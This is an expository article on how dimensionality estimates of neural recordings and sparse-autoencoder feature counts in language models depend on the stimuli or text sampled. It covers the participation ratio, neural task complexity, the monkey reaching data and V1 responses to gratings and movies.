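# How measured dimensionality and feature counts depend on the stimuli or data sampled

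## What is being counted, in brains and in language models?

The dimensionality of neural activity is the number of directions in which the joint activity of many neurons varies. Neuroscientists estimate it from recordings made while an animal views stimuli or performs a task, and they treat it as a measure of how complex a circuit's activity is. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside artificial neural networks, make a related count. They run text through a language model, collect its internal activations, and fit a list of "features" to them. Features are properties of the text that the model seems to track, such as a surname or a legal citation. Both counts come from a sample of inputs, so a small count may mean that the network is simple or only that the sample was narrow.

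### Activity as a cloud of points

The firing rates of three neurons at any moment define a point in a space with three axes, one per neuron. A hundred neurons give a space with a hundred axes, where distances and angles work the same way. In *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity*, Jazayeri and Ostojic (2021) call such a point a neural state and the number of axes the ambient dimensionality, which depends only on how many neurons the experimenter recorded. Similarly, a language model layer with 4,096 units turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a point with 4,096 coordinates.

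Plotted with one axis per unit, population activity, the joint response of all the units to a set of inputs, is a cloud of points that usually fills only part of the space. *Stimuli reduce the dimensionality of cortical activity* (2015) illustrates this with three simulated neurons whose spike counts lie mostly on a plane, so two numbers rather than three are enough to locate nearly every point.

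To find such a plane in real data, researchers start with the covariance matrix, which has one entry for each pair of neurons. An entry is large and positive when the two neurons' activity rises and falls together across inputs, and the diagonal entries are each neuron's variance. Principal component analysis (PCA) uses this matrix to find the direction along which the cloud is most spread out, then the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to the first, and so on until no directions remain. The variance along each direction is an eigenvalue of the matrix. Each direction is a fixed pattern across the neurons, and the activity at any moment is a weighted sum of these patterns. If weighted sums of just two patterns reproduce most of the activity, the data are close to two-dimensional.

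Linear dimensionality is the number of these directions needed to hold most of the variance. Researchers often define "most" with a threshold, such as 80% of the total, and count the fewest principal components that reach it. Gao, Trautmann and colleagues (2017), in *A theory of multineuronal dimensionality, dynamics and measurement*, gathered 20 experiments on macaques, rodents and insects and found that a large share of the variance nearly always fitted into far fewer dimensions than there were recorded neurons. The number depends on the threshold, however. If a recording has eigenvalues 8, 1 and 1, the first component holds 80% of the variance, so an 80% threshold gives one dimension, while a 95% threshold gives three.

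The participation ratio avoids the choice of a threshold. It is the squared sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares:

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λₙ²)

Eigenvalues of 1, 1, 1 and 0 give a participation ratio of 3²/3 = 3, which is the number of directions in use. Eigenvalues of 8, 1 and 1 give 10²/66, or about 1.5, so the two weak directions together add only about half a dimension. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, describe the ratio as a soft count. A tiny extra eigenvalue raises the rank (the number of nonzero eigenvalues) by one but barely changes the participation ratio. They also note that keeping as many components as the participation ratio indicates typically explains 70–80% of the variance, so the ratio is often close to the number of components needed to reach a variance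 threshold in that range.

### Flat spaces and curved sets

Both methods measure the dimension of the flat space that the cloud spans. Intrinsic dimension is instead the number of independent coordinates needed to locate a point within the cloud, however much the cloud curves. Jazayeri and Ostojic give the example of a ring. Its intrinsic dimension is one, because a single angle locates any point on it, but a flat ring spans two linear dimensions and a warped ring spans three or more.

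The gap can be very large. For example, 100 neurons might fire one after another as an animal walks down a corridor, each at its own spot. The animal's position is a single number, so the activity traces a curve. But the curve extends along the first neuron's axis, then the second's, then the third's, and no flat space of a few dimensions comes close to containing it. If the experimenter takes one sample at each neuron's spot, where only that neuron fires, and all the neurons have the same peak rate, the participation ratio is 99, while the intrinsic dimension is one.

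Real recordings show milder versions of this. Perich (2026), in *Dimensionality—neuroscience’s red herring?*, cites the grid cells of the rat entorhinal cortex, neurons whose firing maps the animal's location. In recordings of more than 100 of these cells, the activity lay mostly in about six linear dimensions, and within those it formed the surface of a torus, where two coordinates are enough to specify a point. Perich considers 100-plus, six and two all valid answers to how many dimensions the activity has. De and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Common population codes produce extremely nonlinear neural manifolds*, argue that strong curvature should be common because two broad families of codes often observed in the brain produce it. But *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions* reports that visual responses to a large set of natural images lie in a roughly linear space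 of about 150 dimensions, which leaves little for an "unfolding" method to simplify.

### More features than units

Interpretability researchers use "feature" to mean a property of the input that a network represents, usually as a direction in activation space. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) acknowledge that a satisfactory definition is hard to find, and provisionally define a feature as a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron. They reject "any function of the input" because it would include arbitrary mixtures such as cat-plus-car, and "any property that humans understand" because a network might detect something nobody has noticed yet.

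A layer of n units can have at most n mutually perpendicular feature directions, but the number of directions that can be nearly perpendicular grows exponentially with n. The superposition hypothesis is that networks use nearly perpendicular directions to represent more features than they have units.

Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks to pass five features of unequal importance through two dimensions, and found that the number of features kept depended on how sparse they were. When the features were dense, meaning present in most inputs, the network represented the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, it kept four features, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

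The pentagon also shows why sparsity matters. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72° apart, so a feature at full strength also registers at about 0.31 on each of its two neighbours and at about −0.81 on the two directions further away. A rectifier (a function that sets negative numbers to zero) removes the −0.81. The 0.31 remains as interference, which does little harm as long as features rarely occur together. If they often did, the interference would add up and the network could no longer separate the features that were present from those that were not.

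Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what to generalise from this to full-sized models. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) assumes that far fewer features are active at one time than there are neurons, and that there are far fewer neurons than features. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) also assumes that networks typically use many more features than neurons, but adds that the actual number remains poorly understood.

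The toy pentagon network has a linear dimensionality of two and a feature count of five. PCA cannot return more dimensions than there are units, so even a careful dimension count cannot determine how many features a layer holds.

### How a sparse autoencoder lists features

The usual tool for this is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) assume that each activation vector is a sum of a few unknown feature directions and try to recover those directions from the vectors alone.

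An SAE is a small network with one hidden layer. Its encoder multiplies the activation vector **x** by a matrix, adds a bias and sets negative results to zero. This leaves a list **c** of non-negative numbers, one for each latent, where a latent is one entry in the SAE's dictionary. Each latent also has a direction in the language model's activation space. The decoder multiplies each direction by its latent's number and adds up the results to get **x̂**, a reconstruction of the original vector. Training adjusts the directions so as to make this quantity small:

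‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + α‖**c**‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sum of the latents' activations times a constant α. This penalty pushes most activations to zero, so the SAE has to rebuild each vector from a few latents. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, describe a popular alternative that drops the penalty and keeps only the K largest activations for each input.

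Before training an SAE, researchers choose the width of its dictionary, meaning the number of latents, and the text to run through the language model. Cunningham and colleagues set the width as a multiple of the layer's size. For Pythia-410M, a small language model whose activation vectors have 1,024 entries, a multiple of 2 gives 2,048 latents. Because researchers set this number, it doesn't measure how many features the model has. For one group of experiments, they used about 7 million activations from the first 10,000 entries of the Pile, a large collection of text. The SAE is trained only on the model's activations on the chosen text, without access to the model's weights.

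A latent may or may not match a feature of the model. Cunningham and colleagues found one latent that responded to only some apostrophes, another that covered cases like "I'll", and a third that covered cases like "don't". We can't determine from the dictionary whether the model has one apostrophe feature or three. The researchers also had GPT-4 describe each latent from sample texts, then measured how well the description predicted the latent's activity on other text. For the first five latents of one layer, the correlations ranged from −0.11 to 0.57. Some of the low scores may reflect the limits of the model that wrote the descriptions, but such scores don't justify treating every latent as a clean unit of meaning. Terms also vary between papers. Peng and colleagues, for instance, call the latent's activation a "feature" and the property behind it a "concept".

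### The ceiling that the sample sets

Each input contributes one point to the cloud, and P response vectors span at most P dimensions. PCA lowers this limit to P − 1 because it first subtracts each unit's mean response. The P deviations from the mean then sum to zero, so any one of them follows from the others. Two points, for example, always lie on a single line. With N units, linear dimensionality is therefore at most the smaller of N and P − 1. The participation ratio never exceeds the number of nonzero eigenvalues, so it has the same limit.

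An experimenter who samples only ten of the corridor's 100 spots sees ten neurons fire, and the participation ratio drops from 99 to 9, although the neurons have not changed. Presenting the same ten spots a thousand times would not raise the ratio, because P counts different inputs. When a task's parameters vary continuously, as the angle of a reach does, there is no obvious P to count. For such tasks, Gao and colleagues derive a ceiling on dimensionality that they call neural task complexity.

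The same limit applies to language models, even though researchers can inspect every unit. Chun and colleagues measured the dimensionality of Llama 3's layers using 483 sentences in each of nine languages. Each layer has 4,096 units, but the uncorrected participation ratio for one language could not exceed 482. When they used only a tenth of the sentences, about 48, that maximum fell to about 47, and the uncorrected ratio was well below their corrected estimate.

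Feature counts follow different arithmetic. If an SAE allows K active latents per token, then P tokens can activate at most P × K different latents, so 100 tokens at K = 32 can activate at most 3,200. With millions of tokens, that limit no longer matters, but the kind of text does. A latent that responds only to Arabic script will not fire on any amount of English, and someone who tests it only on English will list it as dead, meaning that it never fired on the sample.

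### Capacity, use and evidence

A phrase like "the dimensionality of this brain area" can mean the number of dimensions the network could represent, the number it does represent over all its inputs, or the number detected in one sample. These numbers can differ by orders of magnitude.

Suppose a layer of 4,096 units represents 1,100 properties of text, each along its own perpendicular direction, all equally strong and independent of one another. A hundred of them are each present in half of all tokens, and the other thousand are each present in one token in 10,000. The layer could hold 4,096 linear dimensions, and many more features in superposition, but over all its inputs it uses 1,100 directions. A sample of 1,000 tokens would on average contain only about 95 of the thousand rare properties, so about 900 directions would not appear in the data.

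More text would reveal the missing directions but would hardly change the participation ratio. A property present in half of all tokens has a variance of 0.25, while one present in one token in 10,000 has a variance of about 0.0001. Over unlimited text the ratio would be about 100.8, so the thousand rare properties together add less than one dimension. An SAE with enough latents might still list many of them separately. Both results would be correct, because the participation ratio weights each direction by its variance and a list of features does not.

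"All its inputs" also needs a definition. Chun and colleagues define the true dimensionality as the value that the participation ratio approaches with unlimited inputs and neurons, each drawn from a particular distribution. They also provide a way to reweight the data when the stimuli differ from those the researcher cares about. So even a perfect estimate is relative to a distribution. If the thousand rare properties appeared in half of all tokens, as they might in a specialised collection of documents, the same layer with the same weights would have a participation ratio of 1,100.

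## Why can a simple task limit the dimensionality of recorded activity?

The 20 experiments that Gao and colleagues surveyed cover memory, decision making, sensory detection and motor control, in areas from the insect olfactory system to the primate prefrontal cortex. In one experiment, 12 dimensions captured a large share of the variance of 993 recorded units; in two others, six dimensions were enough for 842 units and one was enough for 179. The variance thresholds differed, so the counts are not strictly comparable, but the roughly hundredfold gap between the number of units and the number of dimensions is too wide for those differences to explain.

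One possible reason is that the recordings contained too few neurons. A few hundred neurons is a tiny sample of a circuit that has millions or more. If that were the only reason, the remedy would be better recording technology. The number of neurons that researchers can record at once has doubled about every 7.4 years since the 1960s, and at that rate it would take another 100 to 200 years before they could record whole circuits.

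Gao and Ganguli (2015), in *On simplicity and complexity in the brave new world of large-scale neuroscience*, proposed that the task was the more likely reason for the low dimensionality. A monkey that makes the same few reaches hundreds of times puts its motor cortex through a small set of states, which limits how much the activity can vary. In a November 2017 preprint, Gao and colleagues turned this idea into a theorem and tested it on recordings from reaching monkeys. If they are right, recording more neurons during the same simple task soon stops adding dimensions.

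### How often a trajectory can turn

The theory concerns neural activity averaged over trials. An animal repeats a reach many times, and the experimenter averages each neuron's firing rate at each moment over the repetitions. The averaged activity traces a curve over the course of the reach. It changes smoothly, so the pattern across neurons at one moment closely resembles the pattern 10 milliseconds later. The correlation time τ is roughly how long the pattern takes to change appreciably.

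If recorded activity follows a straight path, it occupies one dimension. To enter another, the path has to bend away from the directions it has already taken, and each bend takes a time of about τ. A reach of duration T has time for about T/τ bends, so the number of dimensions can't be much larger than T/τ. With T = 600 ms and τ = 126 ms, T/τ is about 4.8.

The maximum dimensionality depends on how the similarity between two patterns falls as the time t between them grows. If it follows the Gaussian curve exp(−t²/τ²), which fits the reaching data well, the maximum is √(2/π) × T/τ, or about 0.80 × T/τ, which is 3.8 dimensions here. An exponential decay would give exactly T/τ.

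Most tasks vary in more than time. When a monkey reaches in several directions, each condition combines a moment in the reach with an angle. Neurons in motor cortex tend to fire at similar rates for neighbouring directions, so the activity also changes smoothly with angle. The angular correlation length Δ is how far the direction must change to produce an appreciably different pattern of activity. A full circle is 2π radians, so by the same argument the activity at any one moment can span at most about 0.80 × 2π/Δ dimensions across all directions.

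The two ceilings multiply. If time alone allowed four distinct patterns and angle alone allowed three, a population that responded differently to every combination could use up to twelve. The general formula for neural task complexity (NTC) is:

NTC = C × (L₁ × L₂ × … × L_K) / (λ₁ × λ₂ × … × λ_K)

K is the number of task parameters, each L is the range that a parameter covers in the experiment, and each λ is the correlation length of the activity along that parameter. The constant C depends on the shape of the similarity curves. For two parameters with Gaussian curves it is 2/π, so for reaches in all directions the formula reduces to 4T/(τΔ). If M is the number of recorded neurons, the theorem is:

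participation ratio ≤ min(M, NTC)

When the conditions are separate stimuli with no continuous parameter between them, the NTC is simply the number of stimuli.

The number of task parameters limits the intrinsic dimension of the averaged activity, while the NTC, which can be much larger, limits its linear dimensionality. A simple task can keep both low. *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions* reports an intrinsic dimension of about two or three in artificial recurrent networks trained on simple cognitive tasks. These networks mainly had to encode one response angle, and switching that representation on and off accounts for the rest. The small number of parameters matters for this intrinsic dimension, while the participation ratio, a measure of linear dimensionality, depends on how far each parameter ranges relative to its correlation length.

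### Why the ceiling holds

The proof starts from a table X of averaged firing rates, with one row per neuron and one column per condition, and subtracts each row's mean. PCA normally uses the neuron-by-neuron covariance matrix, which is proportional to XXᵀ, where Xᵀ is X with its rows and columns swapped. The same table also gives a condition-by-condition matrix, proportional to XᵀX, whose entries measure how similar the population's activity is in two conditions.

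The two matrices have the same nonzero eigenvalues, apart from an overall scale. If XXᵀu = μu, then multiplying both sides by Xᵀ gives XᵀX(Xᵀu) = μ(Xᵀu), so μ is also an eigenvalue of XᵀX. The participation ratio does not depend on scale, so both matrices give the same value.

The condition matrix is much easier to interpret. Its entries are large for conditions close together in time or angle and mostly fade with distance, whereas the neuron matrix usually has no obvious pattern. The participation ratio also follows directly from the entries, without any need to compute eigenvalues. If c_ab is the entry for conditions a and b, then:

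PR = (sum of all c_aa)² / (sum of all c_ab²)

The numerator depends only on the diagonal entries, which give the size of the response in each condition, so shrinking any off-diagonal entry lowers the denominator and raises the participation ratio. For example, three conditions might have diagonal entries of 1 and pairwise similarities of 0.8, 0.4 and 0. The squares of all the entries sum to 3 + 2 × (0.64 + 0.16) = 4.6, counting each pair twice, and the participation ratio is 9/4.6, or about 2.0. Replacing the three similarities with their average, 0.4, lowers the sum to 3.96 and raises the ratio to about 2.3. Setting them all to zero raises the ratio to 3, the maximum for three conditions.

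Gao and colleagues apply a series of such steps. They average the matrix so that the similarity of two moments depends only on the time between them. Where necessary, they set the similarities between distant moments to zero. This would matter for a rhythmic movement, where the activity keeps returning to the same points, because without those returns it could enter new dimensions. For several parameters, they replace the matrix with a product of one matrix per parameter, chosen so that the sum of squares cannot rise. No step lowers the participation ratio. The final matrix contains only a range and a degree of smoothness for each parameter, and its participation ratio is the NTC.

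For a single parameter, we can calculate the participation ratio by hand. Suppose the experimenter samples the reach at n moments and every diagonal entry is 1, so the numerator is n². Along each row, similarity falls off as exp(−t²/τ²) on both sides of the diagonal. The squared similarities in a row add up to about n/T, the number of samples per unit of time, multiplied by τ√(π/2), the area under exp(−2t²/τ²). With n rows, the denominator is about n² × τ√(π/2)/T, so the ratio is about √(2/π) × T/τ. The n cancels, so sampling the same reach more finely does not raise the ceiling. For several parameters, the eigenvalues of the product matrix are the products of the separate matrices' eigenvalues, so the participation ratios multiply too.

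### Two monkeys reaching for eight targets

Gao and colleagues applied the theory to existing recordings from the motor and premotor cortex of two monkeys, H and G. The monkeys reached from a central point to one of eight targets around it. Monkey H made about 147 reaches in each direction and monkey G about 220. The analysis covered 250 ms before the start of the movement to 350 ms after it.

| | Monkey H | Monkey G |
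|---|---|---|
| Duration T | 600 ms | 600 ms |
| Correlation time τ | 126 ms | 146 ms |
| Angular correlation length Δ | 1.82 rad | 1.91 rad |
| NTC | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| Participation ratio | 7.1 | 4.6 |
| Recorded units | 109 | 42 |
| Participation ratio / NTC | 68% | 53% |

In monkey H, time allows 3.8 dimensions and angle 2.75, which multiply to an NTC of 10.5. The measured dimensionality of 7.1 is two thirds of the NTC but only about a fifteenth of the number of recorded units. If the task limits dimensionality, the measured value should rise and fall with the NTC and hardly depend on the number of recorded neurons.

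To test the first prediction, Gao and colleagues discarded neurons at random, keeping 72 and then 36 of monkey H's 109 units, and 21 of monkey G's 42. The dimensionality stayed essentially the same. They ran this test on slices of the data, such as a single reach direction, where the upper limit on dimensionality is below four, so even 21 neurons were more than enough.

They could not make the task more complex after the recordings were made, so they tested the prediction on simpler subsets of the data. They cut segments of 100 to 600 ms out of the reaches in each direction and found that the dimensionality of a segment rose with T/τ, close to the predicted line. They also held time fixed and measured the dimensionality across the eight directions at 10 ms intervals. The angular correlation length changed during the reach, so 2π/Δ took a range of values, and the dimensionality again stayed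 close to the predicted line.

Gao and colleagues conclude that motor cortex is about as high-dimensional as the task and the smoothness of its activity allow. They predict that the dimensionality of these reaches would not exceed 10.5 and 8.6 even if one recorded all of the roughly 500 million neurons in macaque motor cortex.

### Too few neurons, a simple task or a constrained circuit

Comparing the participation ratio with both M and the NTC separates three situations:

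- **Neuron-limited:** the dimensionality is close to the number of recorded neurons and far below the NTC. Recording more neurons may well reveal more dimensions.
- **Task-limited:** the dimensionality is close to the NTC and far below the number of neurons. Only a more complex task would raise it.
- **Circuit-limited:** the dimensionality is far below both. Gao and colleagues argue that only here can one conclude that the circuit constrains the activity in some way beyond making it smooth.

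They place both monkeys firmly in the task-limited group. A circuit-limited ceiling can come from the wiring. In the model network of *Stimuli reduce the dimensionality of cortical activity*, for example, the number of neuron clusters bounds the dimensionality of ongoing activity.

The classification would be useless if activity always reached its NTC when there were enough neurons. Two simulations show that it can, but doesn't have to. In one, Gao and colleagues generated random activity for 1,000 neurons over two task parameters, with no structure except smoothness. The NTC and the participation ratio were both 26.

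The other simulation is a delay line, a chain of activity patterns that pass signals along in one direction. At each time step, every pattern keeps 0.3 of its own strength and receives 0.7 of the strength of the pattern before it, plus fresh random input. Each pattern is spread over all 400 neurons in the network. Signals move quickly down the chain, so the correlation time is only 7.8 steps, which gives an NTC of about 102 over 800 steps. But the participation ratio is only 40, because patterns near the end of the chain accumulate input from all the earlier ones and dominate the variance. The wiring therefore keeps the dimensionality well below what the duration and speed of the activity would allow.

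### How close is close to the ceiling?

Gao and colleagues compare the ratio of dimensionality to NTC with the efficiency of a neural code. One neuron in the fly's visual system transmits about 90 bits per second about what the fly sees. Its spike train could carry at most 180 bits per second, so the code works at half its capacity. The rate is hard to judge without that limit, just as a dimensionality of 7.1 is hard to judge without knowing that its upper limit is 10.5.

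The theory has no threshold, however, for what ratio counts as close. Monkey H's dimensionality is 68% of its ceiling and monkey G's is 53%, while the figure for the delay line, the model case of a circuit-limited network, is 39%. Monkey G is therefore nearer to the delay line than to the ceiling. The task and the smoothness seem to explain why 42 neurons gave fewer than nine dimensions, but they don't explain why the number was 4.6.

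In the derivation, simplifying the condition matrix leaves the numerator of the participation ratio unchanged, so the shortfall comes entirely from the denominator. Structure that the NTC leaves out accounts for roughly a third of the summed squared similarity between conditions in monkey H and nearly half in monkey G. This structure could include long-range similarities between different phases of the reach, or activity that is much stronger at some moments than at others.

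The ceilings in the table are also slightly too low. The hand calculation uses the whole similarity curve for every row of the matrix, but half of the curve is cut off at the start and end of the reach. This doesn't matter when T is much longer than τ. When T equals τ, the formula gives 0.8 dimensions, although any two distinct points span one. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the formula underestimates dimensionality at small T/τ, and in the reaching data T/τ is only 4 to 5. Accounting for the cutoff in the Gaussian calculation raises the ceilings to about 11.4 and 9.5, which lowers the monkeys' ratios to about 62% and 48%.

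Even a ratio near 100% would not reveal much about the circuit. In *Random neural networks match observed dimensionality of neural population recordings*, Zhao, Pasek and Nemenman (2026) calculated the dimensionality of a network of 800 randomly connected neurons and compared it with the same reaching data. For windows longer than the correlation time, the random network's dimensionality was as low as the monkeys'. It did not match for shorter windows, which they attribute to details of single neurons that their model leaves out. For the longer windows, the theoretically possible values span a range of only about three dimensions, and the prediction for neurons that don't interact is only slightly different. The measurements therefore can't distinguish a specially organised motor cortex from a randomly wired one.

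Zhao and colleagues find that the main obstacle is the duration of the recording, T. The dimensionality of their network approaches its long-run value only when T divided by the correlation time, τ, is much larger than the number of neurons. With 800 neurons and a τ of 100 ms, that means far more than 80 seconds under constant conditions, while a reach lasts about one second. They recommend that experimenters report the dimensionality for several window lengths, together with τ and how they defined it. Their own definition, under which independent neurons gain one dimension per τ, changes monkey H's τ from 126 ms to about 158 ms.

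### What the averages leave out

The eight reach directions are 45° apart, while the angular correlation lengths are 104° and 109°. If the activity varies as smoothly as these lengths indicate, adding more directions would hardly change the result. But the correlation lengths were estimated from the same eight directions, so they would not reveal a group of neurons that distinguished between reaches 10° apart. Because the data sample angle so coarsely, Gao and colleagues used only their other parameter, time, in a separate analysis of the shape of the trajectories.

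Some tasks avoid this problem. *Topological structure of population activity in mouse visual cortex* points out that an animal turning its head must pass through every intermediate angle, so a recording of head direction samples that parameter densely without effort by the experimenter. More generally, the paper concludes from the NTC that the shape researchers extract from a recording depends on the structure of the task as well as the number of cells.

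Averaging over repetitions removes whatever differs from one reach to the next. The monkey may be more attentive on some trials than on others, for example, and such internal changes move the activity away from the averaged path. The NTC does not limit this variation. A single-trial analysis of the same neurons could find dimensions that averaging removes, some of which would be noise while others would reflect something the experimenter did not control.

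Before computing the dimensionality, Gao and colleagues also subtracted the average over the eight directions at each moment. This removes everything the reaches have in common, which may be a lot. According to *Motor Cortical Computations Underlying Natural Dexterous Movement in Freely Flying Bats*, at least half of the variance in primate reaching tasks is similar across movements. The 7.1 and 4.6 dimensions therefore describe how the reaches differ, and would probably change if the shared part were kept.

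### The neurons help to set the ceiling

Neural task complexity (NTC) depends on both the task and the recorded neurons. The experimenter sets the numerator of the formula by choosing how long the reaches last and how many directions they cover. The correlation lengths in the denominator come from the neurons' activity. If monkey H's activity changed twice as fast, with τ = 63 ms, the NTC of the same reaches would be 21. A low NTC can therefore mean that the task is simple, that the circuit's activity changes slowly, or both.

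The range of the task and the smoothness of the activity are hard to separate because the task also influences the correlation lengths. If a monkey reached half as fast and its neural activity slowed in proportion, T and τ would both double and the NTC would stay the same. "Task-limited" is therefore shorthand for a dimensionality close to the NTC, which means that the task's range and the activity's smoothness are together enough to account for it. This doesn't show that the same task would limit a circuit with different dynamics to the same dimensionality.

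Smoothness also limits the claim about recording all 500 million neurons. The theorem holds for any set of recorded neurons, provided that the correlation lengths come from that same set. Extending the ceiling to unrecorded neurons requires assuming that they are statistically like the recorded ones, so that τ and Δ would stay about the same. Gao and colleagues call this assumption critical and list ways it could fail. Neurons further from the electrodes might code for different things, a larger recording might include a second brain area, or the area might contain several cell types with different behaviour. In each case, the new neurons could change the correlation lengths and therefore the ceiling. The theory best suits a single, well-mixed area, and Gao and colleagues think that prefrontal, parietal and motor cortex generally qualify.

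On the same assumption, the formula can estimate the NTC of an experiment before anyone runs it. For a monkey reaching to all points on a sphere around its shoulder, Gao and colleagues estimate an NTC of 25.4, using correlation lengths from the flat reaches. However, they let both of the sphere's angles run through a full circle, which covers the sphere twice. Limiting one angle to half a circle lowers the estimate to about 12.7, only slightly more than monkey H's ceiling for flat reaches.

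### When a simple movement is not a simple task

*How the brain might work* (2017) warns that the low-dimensional signals observed in the brain may be an artefact of overly simple tasks. *Structure and variability of delay activity in premotor cortex* found that activity before reaches on a flat surface mainly encoded the two coordinates of the endpoint and the maximum speed. These three quantities are enough to specify such a reach, and the paper says the low dimensionality might come from the task. It predicts more dimensions for reaches around obstacles or sequences of reaches.

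The study of flying bats fits this expectation. It found dimensionality in motor cortex several times higher than earlier studies had reported for constrained motor tasks. But these were separate experiments that differed in more than the task.

It can be hard to tell whether a task is simple enough to limit dimensionality, because even a physically simple task can produce high-dimensional activity. Amematsro, Trautmann and colleagues (2025), in *Motor cortex flexibly deploys a high-dimensional repertoire of subskills*, trained two monkeys to push forward on a handle that did not move. The force of the push set the height of an icon on a screen, and the monkeys had to make the icon follow a scrolling path of dots. This is physically simpler than reaching, since the arm stays still and the force has only one direction. Yet in recordings of 1,257 and 864 neurons, it took more than 75 principal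 components to capture 90% of the variance.

This is consistent with the theorem. The monkeys followed 12 and 11 different force profiles, on trials lasting 2.25 to 6 seconds, so the averaged activity had far more time to change than in a 600 ms reach. If the correlation time was about 136 ms, the average for the two reaching monkeys, and the activity for each profile was unrelated to the activity for the others, twelve profiles would allow between 160 and 420 dimensions, depending on their lengths. By the standard of the NTC, pushing on a fixed handle was therefore a more complex task than reaching. The measured dimensionality was well below even the lower end of this generous limit, although a count of components at 90% of variance is usually higher than the participation ratio.

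A long task doesn't guarantee high dimensionality, though. Amematsro and colleagues also recorded 134 motor units in one monkey's arm and shoulder muscles. Each motor unit's spikes match those of one neuron in the spinal cord. During the same force-tracking task, only four components captured 90% of the variance in the motor units' activity. The task range was the same for both populations, so the large difference in dimensionality must come from the neurons, through the smoothness of their activity or other constraints on it.

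The experiment also shows that a task's parameters can be hard to list. In one version, Amematsro and colleagues inverted the display, so that pushing harder moved the icon down. They matched the forces to those of the normal version, and after long practice the monkeys performed both well. Motor cortex activity had a similar shape in the two versions but occupied a different part of state space and partly different dimensions. An NTC calculated only from time and force profile would treat the two versions as one task. Amematsro and colleagues attribute the difference to "subskills", separate computations that the motor cortex has learned for different situations. On that view, the relevant range of a task includes how many such computations it uses, which an experimenter can't determine from the physical movement.

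Hypothetically shortening a reach is also a weak substitute for giving an animal more to do. In the Simons Foundation's *The Dimension Question*, Ganguli says that recording from more neurons may not produce richer data because "the dimensionality might be constrained by the task". He recommends using large recordings to study more complicated tasks. After Ganguli presented the theory at a meeting in 2015, the neuroscientist Kenneth Harris began considering what experiment could show whether cortical activity is truly low-dimensional. He and his colleagues later recorded 10,000 neurons in the visual cortex of mice while the animals looked at 3,000 natural scenes.

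## Does measured dimensionality change when the same network gets different inputs?

The reaching and force-tracking experiments used different animals, neurons and tasks, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the input. To isolate it, researchers need to give the same neurons, or the same artificial network, different sets of inputs. Primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes, is a good place to start because researchers know a lot about what single V1 neurons respond to and can check whether a dimension count makes sense.

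### Gratings and movies in macaque V1

In *Stimulus-Driven Population Activity Patterns in Macaque Primary Visual Cortex* (2016), Cowley, Smith and colleagues showed anaesthetised macaques gratings, which are parallel light and dark stripes that drift across a screen. The 12 gratings drifted in directions spaced 30° apart around the full circle, and each appeared for 1.28 seconds on 200 trials. They averaged each neuron's response over the trials, then applied PCA to the responses to each grating separately and kept enough components to explain 90% of the variance.

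To count the dimensions that several gratings need together, they then pooled the components from the separate gratings and counted the distinct directions, leaving out any that were nearly a combination of the others. Two gratings would need twice as many dimensions as one if they evoked activity in entirely separate directions, and the same number if they evoked activity in the same directions. Two gratings 30° apart needed 1.62 times as many, so each shared roughly two fifths of its directions with the other, which is more than randomly chosen directions would share.

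The number of dimensions also changed with the angle between paired gratings, as V1 physiology predicts. It rose until the gratings were 90° apart, then fell, and was lowest at 180°, where the stripes have the same orientation but drift in opposite directions. Most V1 neurons respond to a given orientation whichever way it drifts, and only 16 of the 183 recorded neurons responded less than half as strongly to the opposite direction as to their preferred one. Two opposite gratings still needed more dimensions than a single grating, as expected if a few neurons distinguish the directions.

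In a second experiment, Cowley and colleagues showed two monkeys three 30-second movies, 120 times each. The movies were a rapid sequence of gratings, a natural film of a monkey wading through water, and white noise, in which each square of a 40-by-40 grid took a random brightness in every frame. These have no obvious order, so the researchers applied PCA to the movies themselves, treating each frame as a point with one coordinate per pixel. Capturing 90% of the pixel variance took 24 dimensions for the gratings, 64 for the natural film and 459 for the noise.

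The dimensionality of the neural responses followed the same order in both monkeys, in populations of 61 and 81 neurons. Stronger responses don't explain this order, because the natural film evoked the highest average firing rates, but the noise movie evoked the highest-dimensional responses, even though the neurons' firing rates varied least during it.

The same neurons therefore gave three different counts for three movies. The noise movie evoked most of the directions that the other two did, and no combination of movies needed more than 39 dimensions in one monkey or 52 in the other. An experimenter who had shown only gratings would have missed directions that noise evokes in the same neurons. However, the neural counts could not have kept the nineteenfold gap between the pixel counts, because 61 neurons can't have more than 61 dimensions.

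### One second of film and thirty seconds of film

The movies' ranking by dimensionality depends on how much of each movie is analyzed. When Cowley and colleagues cut the movies into one-second windows of 25 frames, noise still gave the highest dimensionality, but the natural film now ranked below the gratings. Film frames less than a second apart look much alike, while one second of the gratings movie contains at least three orientations.

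To check this explanation, the researchers shuffled the time points across the whole 30 seconds and repeated the analysis. Each one-second sample of the natural film then contained frames from different parts of it, and the film again had a higher count than the gratings. They also started with a one-second window and gradually lengthened it. The count for the natural film grew quickly and overtook the count for the gratings, whose growth soon slowed. It slowed because the response to a new orientation is close to a weighted sum of the responses to orientations that have already appeared.

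A statement such as "natural scenes evoke higher-dimensional activity than gratings" therefore needs to specify the window length. Zhao and colleagues also recommend reporting dimensionality for several window lengths, but here the window length changes which of the two stimuli has the higher dimensionality, as well as the values.

### Why the claims are only relative

Cowley and colleagues make no claim about how many dimensions V1 has. Every count depends on the share of variance that the components must explain and on how different two directions must be to count as separate. Different settings changed the absolute numbers, but the trends with the number of gratings stayed similar at thresholds of 70%, 80% and 90%.

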